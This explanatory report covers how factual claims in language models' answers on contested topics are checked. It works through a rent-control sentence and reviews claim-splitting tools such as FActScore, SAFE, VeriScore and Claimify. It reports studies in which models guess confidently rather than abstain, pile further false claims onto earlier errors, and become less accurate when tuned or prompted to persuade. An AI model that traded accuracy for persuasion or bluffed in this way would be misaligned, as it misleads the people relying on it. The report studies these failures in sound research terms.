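# Checking the factual claims that language models make in open-ended disputes

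## What is being checked, and why an open-ended dispute makes it hard

Checking a language model's claims means comparing each factual statement in its answers with evidence. This is easiest when a question has a known answer, as in a quiz. An open-ended dispute is an exchange about a contested matter, such as rent control, vaccines or an election, with no agreed answer key and no fixed list of permitted arguments. Checking is harder in these disputes because one reply may contain a dozen factual statements and there is no key to compare them with.

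### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes an answer by choosing likely continuations, a word or part of a word at a time. Developers first fit it to a very large body of writing (pretraining), then adjust it with examples, ratings and tests to make its answers more useful (post-training). The resulting program can write a sentence without looking up whether it is true. Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong, because these follow patterns that recur across millions of documents, but they are more likely to get a particular person's birthday wrong, because it follows no pattern.

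Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this observation into a theorem. They start from a sorting task: take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and tell the two apart. A language model can do the sorting, since it gives every statement a probability and one can count everything above a cut-off as valid. The authors prove that a model which sorts badly must also produce errors:

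err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the erroneous share of the model's output, err_sort is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is normally small after pretraining. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

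The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, and a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would not be subject to it. Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for post-training's failure to make models abstain more often. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Human raters also encourage guessing, since they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. But the effect of human feedback is mixed. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work in which it improved truthfulness on several tests,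 as well as the worry that it rewards answers for sounding plausible.

With web search, the system sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the results into the model's input. The model then writes its answer using that input, often adding links. This helps with facts that were rare in the training text, and the links give readers sources to open. Kalai and colleagues hold that their analysis also covers such systems. A search can return a page that is out of date, partisan or about something slightly different, and a model can misreport a good page.

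### Claims, evidence and verdicts

A claim is one statement that can be true or false, taken out of a longer answer so that someone can check it by itself. Taking it out without changing its meaning is a separate problem. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true, such as a measurement, an official record or a witness's account. A source is the document, dataset or person that the evidence comes from, and a single source often holds evidence on both sides. A checker is any person or program that gives a claim a label, called a verdict. One common set of verdicts is "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", the last of which does not mean that the claim is false. Any verdict can be mistaken, because it depends on what evidence the checker had and how the checker read it.

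### A sentence about rent control

Suppose a model arguing against rent control writes: "A Stanford study found that rent control cut the rental housing supply by 15 percent, so it makes cities less affordable." The sentence gives no author, title, year or city, but a reader can trace the figure to *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (2018), by Diamond, McQuade and Qian, three economists then at Stanford. The paper studied a change in San Francisco law. The city had capped rent increases since 1979 but had exempted buildings of up to four units. In November 1994, voters narrowly ended the exemption for those built in 1979 or earlier, while newer ones remained exempt. This let the economists compare tenants and buildings on either side of the 1979 cutoff, within the same zip code, and follow both groups for two decades.

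| Outcome | Estimated effect of coverage |
|---|---|
| Renters living in the newly covered buildings, late 2000s | down 14.5% |
| Renters living in units still under rent control | down 24.6% |
| Owners living in the newly covered buildings | up 8.1% |
| All residents of those buildings | down 6.4%, not statistically significant |
| 1993 tenants still at the same address, 2000–2004 | 3.5 points above the comparison group's 18.3% |
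| 1993 tenants still in San Francisco, 2000–2004 | 4.5 points above the comparison group |
| Rents across the city | "likely" higher; no figure |

The 15 percent is the first row, rounded. It counts people, not dwellings, and covers only the small, older buildings that came under the law in 1994. Its base is easy to mistake because it includes owners. In slides from October 2018, Diamond and colleagues label the measure as renters divided by the buildings' average population in 1990–1994, which is why the 14.5 percent fall and the 8.1 percent rise combine to give the 6.4 percent net fall in the fourth row. Renters made up about 82 percent of residents before the change, so as a share of renters alone the fall was nearer 18 percent. The slides also give a standard error of 7.5 points, so a 95 percent interval would run from roughly no fall to a fall of about 29 percent.

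The drop was smaller for the city as a whole. Small buildings contained about 44 percent of San Francisco's rental stock in 1990, and 15 percent of 44 percent is between 6 and 7 percent. The final figure in the slides is a 6 percent decline in rental supply.

Tenants who already lived in the covered buildings benefited. They stayed longer, and most of those who stayed because of the law would otherwise have left San Francisco. The law raised the likelihood of remaining in the city by 2.8 points for white tenants, 10.7 for Black tenants and 10.1 for Hispanic tenants, with race inferred from names and addresses. But landlords seem to have pushed tenants out where prices rose fastest, and covered tenants ended up, on average, in census tracts with lower incomes and higher unemployment than those of the comparison group.

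The paper infers the rise in citywide rents, reasoning that a smaller supply "likely" raised them, as standard economic theory predicts. It leaves the calculation to a companion paper that models how tenants choose where to live. Early press coverage, repeated by the planning news site Planetizen, put the citywide rise at 7 percent and the fall in renters in controlled units at 30 percent, but the October 2018 slides give the companion paper's estimate of the rise as 5 percent. A model with web search could find any of these pages.

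The first half of the model's sentence is close to the study's abstract, which reads "Landlords treated by rent control reduce rental housing supplies by 15%", wording that Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) kept in the *American Economic Review*. The model dropped the word "treated", which restricted the claim to one class of building. The second half agrees with the authors' general view. *What does economic evidence tell us about the effects of rent control?*, a Brookings summary for general readers, concludes that rent control helps current tenants in the short run and lowers affordability in the long run.

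The model left out the tenants who gained, the word "likely", and the fact that all of this happened in one city, under a law that let landlords convert buildings to condominiums and reset the rent between tenants. It also left out the rest of the literature. CMHC, Canada's housing agency, reviewed 49 studies and found that controls can limit rent growth in the units they cover but often create a second set of units outside the controls. In an earlier version of *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research*, a large review, the economist Konstantin Kholodilin likewise calls controls "quite effective" at lowering rents or slowing their growth. Rents can fall in covered units and rise elsewhere, so neither finding refutes Diamond and colleagues, but a claim that housing became "less affordable" needs to specify whose rent is meant.

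### True, supported, justified, persuasive

People who ask whether a claim "checks out" may mean to ask whether it is true, supported, justified or persuasive. A claim is true if it describes the world accurately. A source supports it if a careful reader would find it stated there or see that it follows from what is stated. It is justified for a given hearer if that person has good grounds to believe it, and it is persuasive if it tends to change hearers' minds.

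A model can repeat a source accurately, link to it, and still make a false claim. According to the Brookings summary, for example, covered tenants were 19 percent less likely to have moved than the comparison group, "relative to the control group's migration rate". But in the study itself, about 82 percent of the comparison group had moved, against about 78 percent of covered tenants, so covered tenants were only some 4 percent less likely to have moved. The 19 percent is the increase in the share who stayed (3.5 points on a base of 18), which the summary presents as a decrease in the share who moved.

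That reader would still be justified in believing the article until somebody did the division, because it describes the researchers' work in detail, comes from a well-known institution, and gives no sign of the error. A lucky guess can be true but unjustified. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right birthday on a fourth attempt, its claim would have been true, but a person who had watched the first three attempts would have had no good reason to believe it.

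Whether a source supports a claim is also a different question from whether a person is justified in believing or stating it. The San Francisco study supports a narrower version of the model's 15 percent claim, but a hearer told only that the figure comes from "a Stanford study" has little basis for believing it beyond the model's assertion. A tenant who watched her own building turn into condominiums is justified in saying so without any document. A true claim can also carry the wrong citation. Massachusetts voters abolished rent control in November 1994, but a model might cite for this Preston and Singh's pamphlet *Rent Control Works* (2018), which doesn't support the claim because it mentions the abolition but not the date.

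Persuasiveness is the property most easily mistaken for the other three. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Special post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and prompting raised it by as much as 27 percent. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them systematically less accurate. This finding is about methods and averages, so a given persuasive claim may well be true, but a listener's change of mind is not evidence that it is.

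### From a quiz question to a dispute

The birthday prompt asks for a single date, which anyone with the birth certificate can check. The rent-control sentence contains at least five claims: that a Stanford study exists, that it reported a 15 percent fall, that the fall was in rental supply, that rent control caused it, and that the result makes cities in general less affordable. A checker might well accept the first and fourth, qualify the second and third, and find too little evidence for the last. A whole reply contains many more claims, and the errors in it may depend on one another. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often justified a wrong answer with further false claims. When shown those false claims separately, the models recognised 67 and 87 percent of them as wrong, respectively. Both models are now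 old, but speakers in a dispute normally have to defend answers they have already given, as the models did in the study.

A reply can also mislead without containing a false claim. Diamond and colleagues' slides have a page headed "Putting it all together" that lists a case for rent control and a case against it. Either side could accurately quote only the list that supports it, and a checker who took the claims one by one would pass them all. A quiz leaves little room for such selective emphasis, because the question fixes what counts as an answer.

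The source itself is also disputed. Preston and Singh, writing for the California renters' organisation Tenants Together, responded to an early draft of the study in March 2018. They accept its findings on protected tenants and call the 15 percent "unremarkable". They reject the step from lost units to higher rents citywide, which they say the draft assumed without analysis, and point to other causes such as the growth of technology jobs. This objection has some merit, since the later text calls the effect only "likely". Their claim that the lost units were a tiny fraction of the city's rental stock is weaker, given that small buildings held 44 percent of it.

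Their main objection is that landlords could convert buildings only because the law had loopholes, so the loopholes are to blame and not rent control. The dispute began over whether supply fell in San Francisco after 1994, but it is now about whether supply would have fallen under a stricter law, which the study did not test. It can easily move on to whether a city owes more to its present tenants than to its future ones, which housing data cannot settle. As the question changes, a verdict on the 15 percent figure remains correct but resolves less of the dispute.

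Someone who wants to check the model's sentence must therefore decide three things before reaching a verdict. First, they must decide whether to check the 15 percent figure, the causal claim, the generalization from San Francisco to cities in general, or the impression left by the whole reply. Second, they must decide whether the burden of proof falls on the model that made the claim or the opponent who doubts it. Third, they must decide how much evidence is enough when the best available estimate comes from one city and its margin of error extends nearly to zero effect.

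## Which statements in an answer can be checked

Programs that check long answers usually split them into separate claims, a step known as decomposition, and look for evidence on each one. This lets the program accept part of a sentence and reject the rest. But the result depends on how the program splits the text and which statements it sets aside as opinion, and it can miss some misleading answers because they contain no false claims.

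### From an answer to a score

The usual method has six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Restore the context that each claim lost in the splitting, such as who "they" are, where something happened and when.
3. Drop whatever cannot be true or false, such as advice, questions and expressions of taste.
4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim, either on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
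5. Label each claim by comparing it with the evidence.
6. Combine the labels into a score, most simply the percentage of claims that the evidence supports.

Designers often merge the first three steps or change their order. These steps can change which claim gets checked, as the model's sentence about rent control shows: "A Stanford study found that rent control cut the rental housing supply by 15 percent, so it makes cities less affordable." Restoring context is difficult here because the sentence does not mention a city. A checker who recognises the study could add "in San Francisco" to the claim, but would then be testing a narrower claim than the model made.

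A checker can also split the sentence in more than one way. The table shows two, with the labels a strict checker might give after reading Diamond and colleagues' study if the only options were "supported" and "not supported".

| Split | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims | A Stanford study found that rent control cut the rental housing supply by 15 percent | not supported |
| Two claims | Rent control makes cities less affordable | not supported |
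| Five claims | Stanford economists studied the effects of rent control | supported |
| Five claims | Their study reported a fall of 15 percent | supported |
| Five claims | The fall was in the rental housing supply | not supported |
| Five claims | Rent control caused the fall | supported |
| Five claims | Rent control makes cities less affordable | not supported |

Both splits are faithful to the sentence, but the two-claim split scores 0 percent and the five-claim split scores 60 percent. Reading the 15 percent as a fall in the whole rental supply makes one claim wrong in each split, which is half of the first but only a fifth of the second. A more lenient checker, who accepted the wording of the study's abstract, would give 50 and 80 percent.

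There is also no obvious point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This divides naturally into one claim per state, but one could also extract "California exists", and every trivial truth like this raises the score.

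### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method its best-known early form. Earlier evaluators had often labelled whole sentences, but 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Min and colleagues instead split biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A model's score is its precision:

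P = S / N

Here N is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the chosen source supports. P is averaged over all answers except those in which the model declined to reply.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) tested biographies of 183 people written by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two early OpenAI models, and by PerplexityAI, which adds web search. Software split each biography into single facts, and annotators corrected the split and checked each fact against English Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of the facts in a biography from InstructGPT, 58.3 percent from ChatGPT and 71.5 percent from PerplexityAI. These figures are dated because all three systems are now old, but the method is still used.

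Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. For each of the three systems, its best variant came within 2 points of the human score. However, wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In the same test, labelling facts at random came within 9 points of the human score for two of the three systems. An accurate overall score therefore does not show that the label on any particular claim is right, and people in a dispute usually want to know about a particular claim.

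Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool, repeats them. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, although Wikipedia is an imperfect reference. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), Walden, Ricci and colleagues used a language model to compare claims in 1,485 biographical articles with their cited sources. The publicly accessible sources did not support about 27 percent of the claims in the main text. Many of those claims may still be true, since articles often also rely on books and paywalled pages.

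Rent control violates all three assumptions. Preston and Singh dispute what follows from the San Francisco data, studies of different cities and outcomes reach different conclusions, and whether a Stanford study exists matters much less than whether cities become less affordable. Min and colleagues say the score is unsuitable when facts are debatable or sources often conflict.

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024 to cover subjects beyond biography. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to clear up vague references and discard irrelevant claims. But Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that it kept FActScore's splitting instructions almost unchanged. It still extracted claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number", and its relevance step discarded some claims that a checker could have tested.

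SAFE also came with a new score. Precision alone rewards caution, since an answer with one safe fact scores 100 percent. The new score, F1 at K, adds a second quantity, recall, which rises with the number of supported claims until it reaches a target K:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If no claim is supported, the score is 0. Suppose K is 16. A short answer with 10 claims, 8 of them supported, has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50, so it scores 0.62. A long answer with 24 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.80. The long answer scores higher even though it has eight unsupported claims and the short one has two. If K is 8 instead, the short answer scores 0.89 and the long one still scores 0.80.

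The choice of K, the target number of facts, can greatly change a model's score. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 in SAFE's tests with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. A high K suits someone who wants a thorough briefing, but in an argument it rewards a speaker for stating more facts.

### VeriScore and Claimify

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only claims that evidence could settle. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with enough detail, such as time and place, to identify it. The program reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so that it can replace "he" with a name. It ignores advice, fiction and opinion. It found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books, but only 0.03 in invented stories. When three raters compared its claims with SAFE's, they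 preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported", so a low score may mean that an answer is false or only that ten search results did not settle the matter. In a human check of 320 claims, search results supported 55 percent, contradicted under 3 percent and left 42 percent undecided. One unsupported claim was that Germany is keeping its competitive edge. A checker would need to draw on many documents to judge a general claim like this, and such claims are common in political argument.

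Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, first selects the checkable part of each sentence, then looks for ambiguity, then splits what remains into separate claims. For example, a sentence saying that AI has helped energy and farming at two companies could mean that each company benefited in both areas or in only one. Claimify uses a language model to assess whether readers who saw the question and the surrounding text would probably agree on one meaning. If not, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. When it adds context to a claim, it puts the added words in brackets so that readers can see what it inferred.

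The two authors also propose that a claim needs more context only if adding it would change the verdict. In their example, John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and a program extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that he opposes health care regulation and reject the claim, although the original sentence was accurate.

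By this test, the 15 percent claim needs context, because it fails for a whole city but passes for the newly covered buildings. Claimify takes context only from the question and the answer, so it could add San Francisco if the user had asked about that city. If neither the user nor the model had mentioned it, the claim should stay general and fail.

Metropolitansky and Larson report that Claimify did better than earlier methods, though by criteria they drew up themselves. Its stages have since become common. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) lists splitting, selecting verifiable content and resolving ambiguity as the core operations of claim extraction. VeriScore also remains in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 doing the labelling. That paper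 sets the target, K, at the median number of supported claims, whereas Song and colleagues used the median number of extracted claims, which is higher. VeriScore results from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

### Where splitting fails

The number of claims extracted from a text depends heavily on the splitting method. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on the same texts. FActScore's instructions produced about 11 claims on average from single sentences written by ChatGPT, and VeriScore's produced about 3. Across all the tests, which included much longer texts, the averages were 22.9 for FActScore, 8.3 for VeriScore and 1.7 for a third method, DyDecomp.

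The authors then compared the labels with human ones using macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. VeriScore's splits scored 69.8, against 65.5 for FActScore's and 65.9 for DyDecomp's, although DyDecomp ran on a different model. A splitter that the authors trained, partly by rewarding it when the checker's verdicts were right, averaged 8.1 claims and scored 71.8. Both very fine and very coarse splitting seem to lower the score, but the best splitter beat VeriScore by only 2 points.

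Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove part of its meaning. Song and colleagues cite the claim that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A program can confirm that he won the title and had the reputation without confirming that the title strengthened the reputation. The word "so" in the rent-control sentence raises the same problem. Magomere and colleagues have their program identify relations of cause, time and attribution before it splits the text, so that the claims keep them.

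Magomere and colleagues also use a stricter way of combining labels for single sentences and short passages, in which a passage passes only if every claim in it passes. The rent-control sentence then fails however one splits it. But one wrong label can also make a true sentence fail. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims and its mistakes are independent, a true sentence passes 86 percent of the time when split into 3 claims, but only 57 percent of the time when split into 11.

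These difficulties help explain why researchers disagree about whether splitting improves verdicts. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. They split the rumours into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators labelled each claim and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The researchers then gave the material to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to decide whether each whole rumour was true or false.

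| What the model received | Macro-F1 (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Smaller claims with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
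| Smaller claims with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

Splitting clearly helped when each claim came with its own evidence and a correct label. Without the labels, the benefit disappeared because the model had trouble combining the claims again. Repeating all the evidence for every claim gave no significant gain in macro-F1 even with correct labels, and with predicted labels the score fell sharply, to 0.434. The results with predicted labels appear to come from a smaller test set, so they are only roughly comparable with the others, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

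The best result is an upper bound, since a checker in real use has neither hand-picked evidence nor correct labels. The result in the last row is closer to ordinary use, and it is worse than not splitting. On MMM-Fact, a collection of fact-checks from many fields, splitting without labels or matched evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, a collection of health claims, it made no significant difference.

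Akhter and colleagues also argue that a cautious labeller, which often answers "unverified", does less harm than one that gives definite but wrong answers. Their results give this little support, because a more cautious program led to final scores of 0.584 with matched evidence and 0.442 with repeated evidence, almost the same as Qwen3-14B's.

### Opinion and missing evidence

A statement may lack support because it is an opinion that evidence can't settle, or because it is a factual claim and the evidence is missing. "San Francisco should put its present tenants first" is an opinion. "Rent control raised rents across San Francisco by 5 percent" is a factual claim, even if a checker finds no evidence for or against it. A program that gives both the same label either penalises speakers for having opinions or treats an unverified factual claim as an opinion.

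Without practice, people disagree about which sentences contain factual claims. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators make this judgment for sentences in Microsoft Copilot's answers. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 in the first practice round. After discussion and more practice, it reached 0.72 on the full set.

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for conversations that distinguishes opinion from missing evidence. The checker splits each turn into claims and compares them with a reference document and with claims from earlier turns. It labels each claim that fails this check as out of scope (mostly opinion and personal experience), contradicted, lacking evidence, or an abstention, in which the speaker declines to answer or admits not knowing.

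In one study, three linguistics students relabeled 227 turns from four existing test collections, claim by claim. Their label differed from the original in 26.4 percent of turns. In 52 of those roughly 60 turns, the original annotators had called the turn verifiable and the students called it unverifiable. "Unverifiable" here means only that the document supplied with the turn did not support at least one of its claims. Someone with a library or a search engine might still have been able to check that claim.

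Lewis and colleagues think the pattern suggests that earlier annotators often mistook subjective content for factual correctness. This explanation fits only the 18 of the 52 turns that contained subjective or uncertain statements. The other 34 contained claims that the document contradicted or did not support, so most of the earlier annotators' errors came from accepting ordinary factual claims too easily. The 26.4 percent figure is not an estimate of the error rate in the four collections, because the researchers chose 40 of the 140 conversations that seemed to contain abstentions or contradictions. They also note that different instructions may have affected the labels.

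Conversations are also harder to check because a speaker can contradict an earlier turn. "My brother lives out of town" and "my brother lives in the city" are compatible as separate claims, since the speaker might have two brothers. In a test on conversations with such contradictions, VISTA running on GPT-5 scored an F1 of 24.9 when it was given only the extracted claims, and 86.1 when it was also given the whole conversation. A checker of disputes therefore needs the full conversation, even if it gives a separate verdict on each claim.

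### Hard cases

Some statements in a dispute are neither plain facts nor plain opinions, and others mislead without being false. The table shows what claim-by-claim checking can do with them.

| Kind of statement | Example | What checking can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "If Massachusetts brings back rent control, it will lose 15 percent of its rental housing." | False grounds now; a false forecast only later |
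| Causal claim | "Rent control drove up rents across San Francisco." | False events; a false causal link only if the splitter keeps the link and the evidence tests it |
| Vague quantity | "Most economists oppose rent control." | An error, once someone fixes the group and the question |
| Value word | "Rent control was a disaster for San Francisco's tenants." | Errors in the word's factual content |
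| Insinuation | "The study's critics wrote for a renters' organisation." | False presuppositions, but not hints |
| Omission | An accurate list of harms that leaves out every benefit | Nothing, if each claim is true |

No evidence available today can settle the forecast about Massachusetts, so a program that filters out speculation will discard it. A speaker could then avoid checks by phrasing claims as forecasts. It is better to extract the grounds for the forecast, which here are the 15 percent figure and the assumption that landlords in Massachusetts would be as free to convert their buildings as those in San Francisco were. A checker can examine the figure now, and the assumption as soon as there is a draft law. The forecast can be checked later if the speaker gives a date and a measure.

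Causal claims are factual, but people find them hard to label. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of customer-service calls for the company Cresta, which might claim, for example, that a customer chose an insurance plan because it covered a particular dentist. Two annotators' agreement was initially 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Guidelines that separated concrete words from interpretive ones raised it to 0.58. It reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed claims that remained ambiguous, mainly ones about feelings and causes. Much of the final agreement therefore came from leaving out the difficult claims, which a checker of political arguments cannot do. For example, the best evidence on the effects of rent control compares buildings on either side of the 1979 cutoff, and a short search result is unlikely to explain that comparison.

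A good survey could refute the claim that "most economists oppose rent control", because "most" implies more than half of some group. The checker first has to decide whether that group includes all economists or only those who study housing, and what "oppose" means. An economist can accept that rent control reduces supply and still favour it because it protects tenants. If a program replaces "oppose rent control" with "believe that it reduces supply", it may find excellent evidence for a different claim.

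Value words often have factual content. One biography in Min and colleagues' test listed *Zero* (2018) among an actress's successful films, and annotators marked this as unsupported because Wikipedia described the film as a commercial failure. Claimify would handle "the disastrous 1994 law covered small buildings" by dropping "disastrous" and checking the rest. Dropping the value word from "a disaster for tenants" would leave nothing to check, but a checker can still ask what facts the speaker has in mind. If the speaker means that the law drove covered tenants out of the city, Diamond and colleagues' data contradict this, since those tenants were more likely to stay. If the speaker means future tenants, those data can't confirm or refute the claim.

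An insinuation suggests a conclusion without stating it. Preston and Singh did write for a renters' organisation, so the claim in the table passes, but the checker does not test the hint that their objections are therefore worthless. A checker does better when the hint depends on a presupposition, which is something the speaker takes for granted. "Why did the authors hide the citywide figure?" presupposes that they hid it. VISTA instructs the model to extract presuppositions as separate claims, and this one is false because the economists' slides give the figure.

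Omissions are even harder to check. Min and colleagues print a model's biography of Mary I of England in which the individual statements are supported. It says that she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it and became queen. F1 at K does not solve this problem because it counts supported claims regardless of which ones they are, so ten more facts about Mary's childhood would raise the score as much as ten facts about her accession.

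To detect an omission, a checker needs some idea of what a fair answer would include. A biography of a queen should surely include how she came to the throne, but landlords and tenants would disagree about what an answer on rent control should include. A checker could compare the answers from both sides and find the true claims that appear in only one, but would still have to judge whether each omission was misleading or just kept the answer short.

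## How accurate models are when they argue

Most claims that models make in political arguments are accurate, but models make more errors when someone sets them up to persuade. The main evidence comes from the 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models argued about politics with adults in the UK. In those experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims counted as accurate. The settings that made models more persuasive usually lowered that share and raised the number of claims, so participants encountered more false claims.

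### Counting and scoring the claims

Each participant first rated their agreement with some statements about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the policy with a model for 2 to 10 turns, which took nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for and given it one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, while others were to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points on the scale.

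Most of the checking was automated. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted the checkable claims from the models' 668,823 messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short reason and links to any sources it used. The average rating was 77. These ratings measure the accuracy of the claims themselves, unlike audits of chatbots' references, which check whether a cited page supports a claim.

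The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. This cut-off is generous, since a claim rated 51 counts the same as one rated 100. The scale also has no label for missing evidence, so a claim that the search could neither confirm nor refute still got a score.

To test the programs, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers, who counted the claims in 198 messages and scored their accuracy. The researchers averaged the fact-checkers' figures for each message and compared the averages with the programs' figures. The correlation was 0.87 for the counts and 0.84 for accuracy, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The programs can therefore probably tell a mostly accurate message from a mostly inaccurate one.

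A correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of scores. Suppose people give three messages 30, 50 and 70 points, and a program gives the same messages 50, 70 and 90. The correlation is a perfect 1, but only one message scores above 50 in the people's ratings, compared with two in the program's. The correlation of 0.84 therefore does not confirm that 81 percent of the claims were accurate. It better supports comparisons between models, because a constant error would cancel out.

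The 0.84 correlation also doesn't measure how often the program judges a single claim correctly. It compares scores for whole messages, where opposite errors can cancel out, as they did in FActScore's averages. Even for whole messages, the program's scores account for only about 71 percent (0.84 squared) of the variation in the human scores.

Agreement would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, and messages that differ so much are easy to rank. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models in the study, so the test is weak evidence of how well the program judges a less accurate one. The two fact-checkers' own accuracy scores appear to have correlated at only 0.67, so some of the program's apparent mistakes may be cases on which careful people differ.

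### More claims, and more of them wrong

Instructions can greatly affect a model's accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. A typical conversation would therefore have contained at least nine inaccurate claims, rather than about two.

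The paper's supplement provides the data for the same comparison across all four models in the third and last experiment. The table shows what changed when a model was told to use information rather than given any other instruction.

| Model | Extra claims per conversation | Change in share of accurate claims | Persuasive effect, other instructions | Persuasive effect, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
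| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7.9 | −5 points | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 18.4 | −16 points | 11.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 14.0 | −10 points | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 22.2 | −28 points | 9.0 | 11.8 |

All four models became more persuasive and less accurate, but the two changes were not in proportion. xAI's Grok-3 lost 28 points of accuracy but gained less persuasiveness than GPT-4.5, which lost 10.

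Accuracy fell even though the instruction asked for high-quality facts. One plausible reason is that a model runs out of well-known facts and moves on to details that were rare in its training text, where errors are more likely. Another is that the search program had more trouble confirming obscure claims and failed to credit some true ones. If so, the real fall in accuracy was smaller than the measured one.

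Training also mattered. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade the listener most, and sent that one. For Meta's open-weight Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

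Newer models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, about 70 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, 13 points lower than for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older. But GPT-4.5 reached 81 percent in the third experiment. Since one model's accuracy can differ by 11 points between experiments, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is more accurate than the other.

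Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone used every method at once. They had a statistical program predict how persuasive each conversation would be, based on the model, its training, the instruction and whether the model had information about the listener. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved listeners by 15.9 points on average, against 9.4 for all conversations. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30.0 percent of them inaccurate, while the figures for all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent. Multiplying the number of claims by the inaccurate share gives the expected number of wrong claims:

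Most persuasive settings: 22.5 × 0.300 ≈ 6.8

All conversations: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

The inaccurate share nearly doubled and the models made four times as many claims, so the number of wrong claims rose more than sevenfold. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 5 to about 16. In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly different figures for the most persuasive settings: 22.1 claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, or about 6.6 wrong claims.

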